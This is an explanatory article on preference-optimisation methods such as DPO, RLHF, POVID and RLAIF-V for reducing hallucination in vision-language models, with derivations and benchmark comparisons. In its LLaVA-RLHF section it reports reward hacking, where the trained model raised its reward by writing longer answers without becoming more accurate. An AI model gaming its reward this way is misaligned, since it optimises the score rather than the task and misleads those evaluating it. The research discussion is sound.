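# Preference optimisation for aligning vision and language in multimodal models

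## What is modality misalignment, and what does preference optimisation do about it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and responds in text. It can answer questions about photographs, describe scenes and read charts. VLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make statements that the image does not support, such as mentioning a fork when the table holds only a knife and a plate. One explanation is modality misalignment, in which the part of the model that processes images and the part that produces language both work well, but the answer still does not follow the image.

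Preference optimisation is a family of training methods first used on text-only models. These methods train a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one better and one worse, and shift it towards the better one. Since 2023 researchers have applied them to VLMs, hoping that a model trained to favour true descriptions over plausible false ones will rely more on what the image shows.

### The parts of a vision-language model

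A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The projector connects the two by mapping the encoder's vectors into the space the language model uses for words, so the language model receives the image as extra tokens alongside the question.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which is close to the simplest version of the design. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot, and its projector is a single matrix.

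The encoder and the language model come from separate training runs, and LLaVA's training joined them in two stages. The first stage froze both networks and trained only the matrix, on about 595,000 captioned images. The second kept the encoder frozen and trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. GPT-4 wrote these samples from captions and object locations in text form, without seeing the images. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce good answers it is given.

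*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) then introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels and enlarged the fine-tuning set to 665,000 samples, all from public data. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors. The model suits experiments because it is open and takes little compute to train. Most early results on preference optimisation for VLMs concern its smaller version, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a seven-billion-parameter language model and is much weaker than current models.

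### How text can override the image

In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of the answer from the image, the question and the tokens before it. When the text alone makes the next word nearly certain, the model can predict it well without the image. The language model's earlier training on text also strongly influences its predictions. Its language prior is what it would predict from the text alone.

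Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, illustrate the effect with a picture of a knife and a plate. The model has to complete a sentence saying that the image contains a knife and another object. When the researchers added moderate noise to the picture, "fork" became more probable than the correct "plate", although a person could still easily recognise the image. With more noise, "pixel" became the most probable word, because the noise was now the most noticeable thing in the picture. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first error to objects often occurring together in the training data. Their training method, POVID, uses such errors as rejected answers.

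The example suggests that the VLM weighs two sources of evidence and follows the text once the image becomes hard to read. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, formalised this idea in a two-parameter model, which treats image and text as independent evidence that the VLM combines with its prior beliefs, subject to a bias for each modality. The fitted model correctly predicted which source a VLM would follow for combinations of degraded image and degraded text that were not used to fit it. It also explains how a VLM can give more weight to visual evidence and still follow the text when the textual evidence is strong enough.

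How often a VLM follows its prior over the image depends heavily on the question. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs counted the legs of animals in pictures altered to show one leg too many, such as a three-legged bird. Their average accuracy was 2.12%, because they mostly relied on what they had memorised about the species. VLMs can also follow the image when the question calls for prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge while looking at an image that contradicted it. Their accuracy was 86 to 96% without the conflict but fell to between 17.7 and 55.7% with it, because they reported what they saw.

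In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test. Five models filled a blank in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The models also answered direct questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. The researchers scored the language prior as the probability a model gave to its own text-only guess, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. Even in cases where a model had answered every direct question correctly, all five models completed the caption less accurately when the prior score was 0.99 or higher, by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Some of these groups held only a few dozen cases, so the individual differences are uncertain. Fang and colleagues add that the bias is harder to observe in stronger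 models, which more often use the image to correct a misleading expectation.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tried to locate the fault inside the model by training simple classifiers, known as probes, on the vectors at successive points in the network. On dog breeds and bird species, a probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder was right 92.1% of the time and a probe after the projector 88.0%, while the model's written answers were right 27.3% of the time. The probes had a slight advantage because they were trained on the task. But a probe on the language model's output reached only 30.0%, so the problem is more than a failure to put the answer into words. Chandhok and colleagues attribute it to the joint fine-tuning, noting that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 samples concern dog breeds. On counting, accuracy fell much less, from 94.0% after the projector to 81.0% in the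 answer.

This is a fairly clear case of modality misalignment, because the information is available but the answer does not reflect it. Other errors have different causes. Chandhok and colleagues found that the encoder's features were already weak for spatial relations such as left and right. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less when the image resolution was raised to 448 by 448 pixels. They attribute this to training, where a model learns to invent details if the descriptions contain many that it cannot make out in the image. Preference optimisation cannot supply information that the encoder never passed on.

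### Two neighbouring terms

Modality misalignment is a problem of behaviour, which one detects by comparing a model's answers with images. The "modality gap" is a separate, geometric property of CLIP and similar models, which place images and texts in one shared space of vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named it in *Mind the Gap* (2022). Although training pulls each image towards its caption, the images as a group occupy one region of the space and the texts another. In CLIP the centres of the two groups lie 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Liang and colleagues thought it unclear that having no gap would be desirable, and found that widening it could improve classification. They traced the gap to the random starting weights and the training objective, but later experiments have cast doubt on parts of that account. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal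 representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic understanding of how the gap arises.

In the wider field, "alignment" usually means bringing a model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values. The same phase of training can serve both this kind of alignment and the alignment of vision with language. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of multimodal models into pre-training, instruction tuning and alignment with human preference. It lists fewer hallucinations among the goals of the last phase, along with safety, better conversation and stronger reasoning. However, a preference pair that contrasts a true caption with a false one mostly records what is in the picture and contains little information about human values.

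### Direct preference optimisation

Most methods for VLMs start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived for text models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. One step in the short derivation matters a good deal once images are involved.

Let x be the input, which for a VLM means the image and the question together, and let y be an answer. A preference pair consists of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same x. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is then

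p(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp r(x, y_w) / (exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Two equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Next comes the aim of training. The model should earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began:

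maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y given x, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

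This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and scales up the answers with high rewards:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum over all answers y of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise can be written as KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the minimum is where the divergence is zero, which makes π_opt the best model. This result is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and calculating it would take too much computation.

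Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

This is the implicit reward: it expresses how good an answer is through how much more probable training has made it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. (It no longer does if the two sides of the comparison have different images, which complicates some later methods.) Putting the trainable model π in place of π_opt gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

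loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Lowering this loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Each pair counts in proportion to how wrongly the implicit reward currently ranks it, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, their model produced strings of repeated words.

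In an invented example, the picture again contains a knife and a plate. The chosen answer mentions both, and the rejected answer replaces the plate with a fork. Let β be 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies its probability by about 148, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5 nats. The margin is now 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, σ(1) is about 0.731, and the loss has fallen to about 0.313. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the correct answer can become less probable while the loss improves.

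### What DPO replaces

Supervised fine-tuning on the same picture would use only the correct answer. It would make "a knife and a plate" more probable, but its loss has no term that specifically penalises "a knife and a fork". DPO's loss includes such a term. This is its main appeal for reducing hallucination, because the wrong answer is often fluent and differs from the right one by a few words.

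The older way to learn from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on the judgements, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. PPO limits the size of each update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this setup keeps four models in memory, while DPO needs two.

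Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores answers that the model produces as it trains. Xiao and colleagues judge DPO to be more sensitive to mislabelled pairs and weaker on inputs unlike its training data. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) rate it more favourably for VLMs in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*. They describe it as stable, light on compute and often equal to or better than reinforcement learning on benchmarks. Both assessments could be right if the benchmarks resemble the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on text, in models of up to six billion parameters, so their original experiments can't show which assessment holds for images.

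### How researchers measure hallucination

Five measures recur in this literature. The oldest, CHAIR (2018), compares the objects a caption mentions with those in the image. It has two versions: CHAIR_i is the share of all object mentions that are false, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one false mention. Suppose a picture shows a knife, a cup and a bowl on a table, and the caption reads "a knife, a fork, a cup and a bowl on a table". One of the five mentions is false, so CHAIR_i is 20% and CHAIR_s is 100%. If a second caption also mentions five objects and gets all of them right, CHAIR_i across both captions falls to 10% and CHAIR_s to 50%.

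The two versions of CHAIR can give very different impressions of the same model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhou and colleagues measured a CHAIR_i of 12.7%, meaning about one object mention in eight was false, and a CHAIR_s of 66.8%, meaning about two captions in three contained at least one false mention. Neither version penalises a caption for leaving objects out, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

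POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. The absent objects are chosen at random in the first set of questions, from common objects in the second, and from objects that tend to appear alongside those in the image in the third, "adversarial" set. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms. Liu and colleagues reported F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the three sets.

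MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions about images. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of the objects in the image, then scores it from 0 to 6. The score therefore depends partly on the judge, and reflects how informative an answer is as well as whether it is true.

Object HalBench adapts CHAIR to long descriptions, using a language model to pick out the objects mentioned. Like CHAIR, it reports both the share of object mentions that are hallucinated and the share of responses that contain a hallucinated object. AMBER covers 1,004 images with detailed human annotations. It includes free descriptions and yes-or-no questions, and the questions also test attributes and relations. For the descriptions, it reports hallucination rates and object coverage, which is the share of the objects present in the image that the answer mentions.

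## Where do the preferred and rejected answers come from?

DPO needs pairs of answers and a judgement of which answer is better. This judgement is harder to get for images than for text, because the judge has to check every statement against the picture. In 2023 and 2024, research groups tried people, stronger models, open models and automatic scores as judges. Some groups avoided the comparison by taking an answer they assumed to be correct and adding errors to it to create the rejected answer. Nearly all of this work used models from 2023, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest.

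### People as judges

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first VLM trained with RLHF. They set aside 10,000 of LLaVA's training conversations and had the model write new answers to the last question in each. Crowdworkers compared two answers at a time and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they tied. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

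A reward model was trained on the comparisons. It was a copy of the VLM with an output layer that gives a single number. PPO then tuned the VLM on about 72,000 other prompts.

Early runs suffered from reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without giving better answers. The reward model was built from a VLM whose vision and language were poorly aligned, so it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. The VLM being trained could raise its reward by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra text about each image. For photographs from COCO, a large dataset with captions and object labels, this text was five human-written captions. For some reasoning questions, it was a human-written explanation of the answer. The reward model received this text during its training and when it scored answers, but the VLM being trained never did. The researchers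 also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

The seven-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 on MMHal-Bench after supervised fine-tuning, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF, and 2.1 after RLHF with the extra facts. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the quality of conversations and descriptions, ordinary RLHF raised the score from 86.3 to 93.4. So without the facts, the reward model improved GPT-4's quality ratings but did not make the answers more accurate. The gain of 0.3 from adding the facts is small for a test with 96 questions.

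Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF-V* that ranking makes poor use of annotators. Two long descriptions usually have different strengths and errors, so people often disagree about which is better. A ranking also doesn't show where the errors are, and the two answers differ in many words that don't affect accuracy. Their annotators instead rewrote only the false parts of a model's answer. The corrected version is the preferred answer and the original is the rejected one. The dataset has only 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

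Most of the words in such a pair are identical, and standard DPO gives every token the same weight. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected tokens more weight by replacing the log-probability of an answer with

log π(y | x) = (1/N) · ( sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ · sum of log p over corrected tokens )

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ · number of corrected tokens

Here p is the probability of a token given the input and the tokens before it, and γ is 5. In a 60-token answer with six corrected tokens, the corrected tokens carry 30/84, or about 36%, of the total weight instead of 10%.

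The starting model was Muffin, a VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MHumanEval, where people mark every type of hallucination in responses to 146 prompts, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Only part of this improvement came from the preference pairs, because the recipe also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a human-labelled set of short questions about images, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. With standard DPO on the corrected pairs the rate was 57.5%, so the special weighting accounts for two percentage points, or about three responses out of 146.

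The evidence for the pairs themselves is better. When trained on 200 of them, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

### A stronger model as judge

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images. They collected 80,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12 VLMs, answer each one. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, for faithfulness to the image and for ethical problems. The researchers ranked the answers by the average of the three ratings and formed up to six pairs per instruction, dropping ties. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, on these pairs with DPO and named the resulting model Silkie.

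In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) expanded the dataset to 82,400 instructions and 399,400 pairs. They put the cost of the ratings at $0.004 per instruction, which comes to about $330 for the whole dataset.

GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of 100 comparisons in the 2023 version and on 76% of 200 in the larger 2024 test. In the 2024 test, the humans also agreed with each other 76% of the time, so GPT-4V was about as reliable as another person at judging which answer was better overall. However, its ratings for faithfulness and helpfulness had almost the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that how helpful an answer seemed influenced its faithfulness rating.

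Averaging the ratings can also hide errors. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it ranks above an answer rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4, even though the first is less faithful to the image. In the RLHF-V evaluation, people found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's own responses.

Silkie improved on a wide range of tests. Its score rose from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and from 45.7 to 49.9 on MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic. To compare AI and human feedback, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 RLHF-V pairs and, separately, on a VLFeedback sample of the same size. Each dataset mostly improved what its judges had looked for. The RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on the reasoning part of MME, a broad benchmark. The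 VLFeedback sample raised scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME, and left the MMHal-Bench score about the same.

GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote answers, so Li and colleagues could test whether its ratings were needed by always using its own answer as the chosen one and another model's as the rejected one. In both versions of the paper, training on GPT-4V's ratings worked better than training on these pairs. In the 2023 version, the model trained on the pairs scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench, slightly below Qwen-VL-Chat without this training. Its perception score on MME rose slightly in that version, from 1,441 to 1,461, but fell from 1,439 to 1,210 in the second. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the model writing detailed answers where the benchmark required a fixed format.

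### Corrections by GPT-4

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HA-DPO, which automates the kind of correction that people did for RLHF-V. A VLM describes 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people annotated the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph in detail. GPT-4 compares each description with the annotations and corrects any false sentences. The corrected description becomes the preferred answer, and the original becomes the rejected one.

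In the first pairs, the chosen answers were partly in GPT-4's style and the rejected ones in the VLM's own, so DPO could separate them by style without learning anything about hallucination. Models trained on these pairs eventually repeated the same word or sentence over and over. Zhao and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both answers without changing whether each was true. Three rounds of rewriting gave 6,000 answers of each kind, and turning descriptions into questions and answers brought the total to about 16,000 pairs. The drawback is that neither answer is in the VLM's own words any more.

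Training raised the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, from 51.1% to 86.1% on the random set of POPE. But the model had answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions before training, so much of the gain came from answering "yes" less often. The effect was much smaller in free descriptions, where the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

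Tests by other groups gave mixed results for the LLaVA version of HA-DPO. Li and colleagues measured a fall on MMHal-Bench from 2.42 to 2.24, meaning slightly worse answers. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a small rise, from 1.86 to 1.98. They also found hallucinations in 53.4% of the HA-DPO model's MHumanEval responses, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA without HA-DPO. The two groups' starting scores on MMHal-Bench differ a lot, so scores on that benchmark are only comparable within one publication.

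### POVID: errors added to a good answer

POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead starts with answers assumed to be correct and creates false ones. The preferred answers are the original answers in 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the GPT-4-written data used to fine-tune LLaVA. POVID pairs each one with two rejected answers.

GPT-4V writes the first rejected answer. It receives the image, the question and the original answer, and rewrites the answer so that it keeps its general meaning but contains mistakes. For captions, the mistakes suggested in the prompt are adding objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this one, changing the number of objects or the relations between them, and changing attributes such as colour. For example, one image shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the false caption adds fishing poles. For questions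 that need reasoning, GPT-4V puts errors into the reasoning and changes the final result only if the errors require it.

The second rejected answer comes from the VLM itself, while it is training. POVID adds random noise to the image v, in the way that diffusion models do when they learn to generate images:

v_noisy = √a · v + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is pure noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks with every noise step. Zhou and colleagues used 500 steps.

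The VLM does not write freely about the noisy image. Instead it predicts one token at a time, always continuing from the correct text. Let x′ be the input with the noisy image. Token number i of the rejected answer is

y_n,i = the token t with the highest π( t | x′, first i − 1 tokens of the chosen answer )

This technique is called teacher forcing. Suppose the chosen answer is "a knife and a plate on a table". At "plate", the model may guess "fork" because of the noise. It then predicts the next token from the correct text, including "plate", so it probably continues with "on a table". The result is "a knife and a fork on a table", which differs from the chosen answer only where the model was wrong.

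Because POVID repeats this step throughout training, the rejected answers reflect the model's current mistakes. However, the model guesses each token without using its earlier wrong guesses, so an error several tokens long may not form a sensible phrase.

The loss combines all three answers. With y_w for the chosen answer, y_t for GPT-4V's false version and y_n for the guesses from the noisy image, it is

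loss = −log σ( α·A − β₁·B − β₂·C )

A = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )

B = log( π(y_t | x) / π_ref(y_t | x) )

C = log( π(y_n | x′) / π_ref(y_n | x′) )

The coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each answer. If β₂ is zero and the other two are equal, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The third term does not fit the derivation of DPO, because y_n is conditioned on a different image from the other two answers. The partition functions therefore do not cancel, and the loss leaves them out. The term also makes "fork" less probable when the image is noisy. This effect is meant to carry over to clean images, but only experiments can show whether it does.

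Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for three passes through the data with GPT-4V's false answers alone, and then for one pass with the full loss. They also tested each kind of rejected answer separately:

| Rejected answers | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's false answers only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
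| Noisy-image guesses only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

GPT-4V's false answers contributed the most. The noisy images also reduced hallucination in captions. On their own, however, they slightly lowered the POPE score, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every benchmark. The full method slightly improved general abilities, raising the score on MM-Vet from 30.5 to 31.8 and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 63.0 to 64.9. These baselines come from the main comparison because the ablation's baseline row repeats the scores of a model trained on VLFeedback, apparently by mistake.

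Later tests found much smaller effects on captions. Yu and colleagues measured hallucinated objects in 48.1% of POVID's responses on Object HalBench, against 54.5% for the base model. POVID was no better than the base model on MHumanEval, at 67.8% against 67.1%. The developers of mDPO, a later training method, also list POVID close to its base model on MMHal-Bench. But POVID's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 82.9%, compared with 73.5% for the base model, and was the highest of any seven-billion-parameter model in the comparison. Li and colleagues list the same gain on MMHal-Bench as Zhou and colleagues, but found that the perception score on MME fell from 1,511 to 1,424.

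Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested the public version of POVID on 500 COCO images. POVID lowered CHAIR_i by only 0.72 percentage points, about a tenth of the 7.3 points originally reported. Before POVID training, the model's CHAIR_i was 14.4% in Lee's test and 12.7% in the original, so the difference between the two results comes mostly from the tuned model's scores. Perhaps the public weights differ from those that Zhou and colleagues tested, or their prompt and length limit suited the tuned model better. In Lee's test, the tuned model mentioned as many of the objects present as the untuned one, so its small gain did not come from saying less. No independent test has yet confirmed the large reduction in false captions.

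### Open models and automatic scores as judges

RLAIF-V, the method of Yu and colleagues, needs neither annotators nor a commercial model. It makes the judge's task easy enough for an open VLM, in four steps:

1. The model being trained answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings and different random seeds. The answers then have a similar style, which avoids the problem that HA-DPO had to fix by rewriting.
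2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fork on the table?"
3. An open VLM looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no" to each question.
4. The score of an answer is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt. It also discards pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. After training on these pairs, the model writes new answers and the process repeats.

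Splitting answers into claims produced much better preference pairs and a model that hallucinated much less. When the judge rated whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and the trained model hallucinated objects in 53.1% of its responses on Object HalBench, hardly better than the untrained model's 54.5%. When it rated claims separately, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs and the hallucination rate fell to 20.6%. People agreed with 92.3% of the pairs from VLFeedback, and training on those gave a rate of 37.9%.

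The complete method brought LLaVA-1.5-7B down from 54.5% to 10.5%, with LLaVA-NeXT, a newer 34-billion-parameter model, as the judge. The judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. OmniLMM, an open 12-billion-parameter VLM, judged its own answers and went from 19.4% to 4.5%.

This scoring rule subtracts points for false claims but adds none for true ones, so a cautious answer with few claims can outscore a detailed one with a single mistake. The length filter only partly fixes this problem, because a long answer can still mention few things.

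*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) describes Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), in which the model scores its own answers one sentence at a time using a two-part reward. The first part is a score from the VLM's own language model for how well the sentence follows the instruction. On its own, this score would tend to favour sentences that the language prior already makes likely. The second part corrects for this by measuring how close the sentence and the image are in CLIP's shared space. A coefficient λ balances the two parts. The image encoder used for the CLIP score matches the one inside the VLM, so the check takes little compute, but it probably shares some of the model's weaknesses. For example, a CLIP score is unlikely to catch errors about left and right, where the encoder's features are already weak.

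CHAIR-DPO takes its reward from the CHAIR metric, so answers with a smaller share of false objects rank higher. If an image already has object labels, scoring an answer takes almost no compute and needs no AI judge. But the labels cover a fixed list of objects (80 categories in COCO), and the metric ignores colours, numbers and relations. Like RLAIF-V's rule, it doesn't penalise omissions. Lee found that CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V, CSR and HA-DPO all mention fewer of the objects present than the untrained model does. A good CHAIR score is also weaker evidence for CHAIR-DPO than for the other methods, because its model was trained on that metric.

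### Does the chosen answer have to be correct?

The six methods with the best-documented data differ in where the answers come from and in who decides between them:

| Method | Source of the answers | Amount of data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | The model's own answers | 10,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers |
| RLHF-V | The model's answer and a corrected version | 1,400 prompts | Annotators |
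| VLFeedback | Four of 12 different VLMs | 399,400 pairs | GPT-4V |
| HA-DPO | The model's answer and a corrected version, both reworded | About 16,000 pairs | GPT-4, using human annotations |
| POVID | A training-set answer and two false versions | 17,000 examples | None |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own answers | At most two pairs per prompt | An open VLM |

Zhou and colleagues argue that the chosen answer should be correct from the start. When a judge ranks two answers about an image, both may be wrong, and the model may learn little about what the image shows. Suppose a picture contains only a knife and a plate. One answer says "a knife, a plate and a cup", and the other says "a plate, a fork and a spoon". The first is better, so it becomes the chosen answer, but training on it also favours the false "cup". If both answers had mentioned a cup, the model would have learned almost nothing about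 that mistake. Comparing two wrong answers can still be useful, since this pair discourages "fork" and "spoon".

Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit their argument. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on several datasets and measured how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The rate was 66.8% before training, 56.3% with VLFeedback, 54.0% with the human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, 44.6% with the corrected answers from RLHF-V and 31.8% with POVID. The two datasets whose chosen answers were corrected or assumed to be correct gave the lowest rates. But the datasets also differ in size, style and question type, and Zhou and colleagues partly attribute POVID's strength in describing images to its many long captions.

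RLAIF-V's results suggest that judging accurately between two similar answers matters more than having a flawless preferred answer. The method ranks two of the model's own answers, both of which may contain errors, yet in tests by Yu and colleagues it reduced hallucination on Object HalBench far more than POVID did. That comparison isn't a clean test, because RLAIF-V also renewed its pairs as the model improved. In another of their experiments, the hallucination rate was 10.1% with RLAIF-V's pairs and 28.5% with the human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V. The rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7% when they no longer required all candidate answers to come from the same model under the same conditions.

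POVID's chosen answers are not always correct either. GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images, and Sun and colleagues found that some contradict the picture. LLaVA had already learned to reproduce this kind of data during fine-tuning, so most of what is new in POVID's pairs must come from the rejected answers. An experiment by Sun and colleagues is consistent with this. They used their reward model to filter LLaVA's fine-tuning data and trained a model on what was left, without any rejected answers. Its results on MMHal-Bench and POPE hardly changed. One reason they suggest is that the model never received negative feedback on its own hallucinations. Another is that the reward model may have been too weak to filter well.

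A good description can make a model worse if it contains details the model cannot see. In an experiment for RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its MHumanEval responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the rate of the original Muffin model. They concluded that the model had learned to give more detail than its perception could support. The effect may be weaker in DPO, since this experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but it is consistent with the Silkie experiments, where always choosing GPT-4V's answer gave poor results. Correcting the model's own answer carries less of this risk, because the correction mostly keeps to things the model had already tried to describe.

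## Which preference pairs teach the model most?

A corrected answer can be true and still teach a model little if the model would almost never have written it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this explains much of the difference between training sets. They call an answer on-policy if the model is reasonably likely to produce it before DPO begins, and off-policy otherwise.

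By this measure, many of POVID's rejected answers are off-policy, and so are the corrected answers in RLHF-V and HA-DPO. RLAIF-V's pairs are on-policy, although both answers in a pair may contain the same mistake.

### Why an unlikely answer is hard to learn

The argument starts from the exact solution behind DPO, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp( r(x, y)/β ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their probabilities stay in the same proportion. In an invented example with β = 0.1, the picture shows a knife and a plate, and every correct answer has a reward of 1:

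| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a knife and a fork" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.00009 |
| "a knife and a plate" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9999 |
| A person's more elaborate correct answer | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000003 |
| All other answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |

The error almost disappears, but its probability goes to the correct answer the model could already give. Doubling the reward for the person's answer would raise that answer's probability to only about 0.00007.

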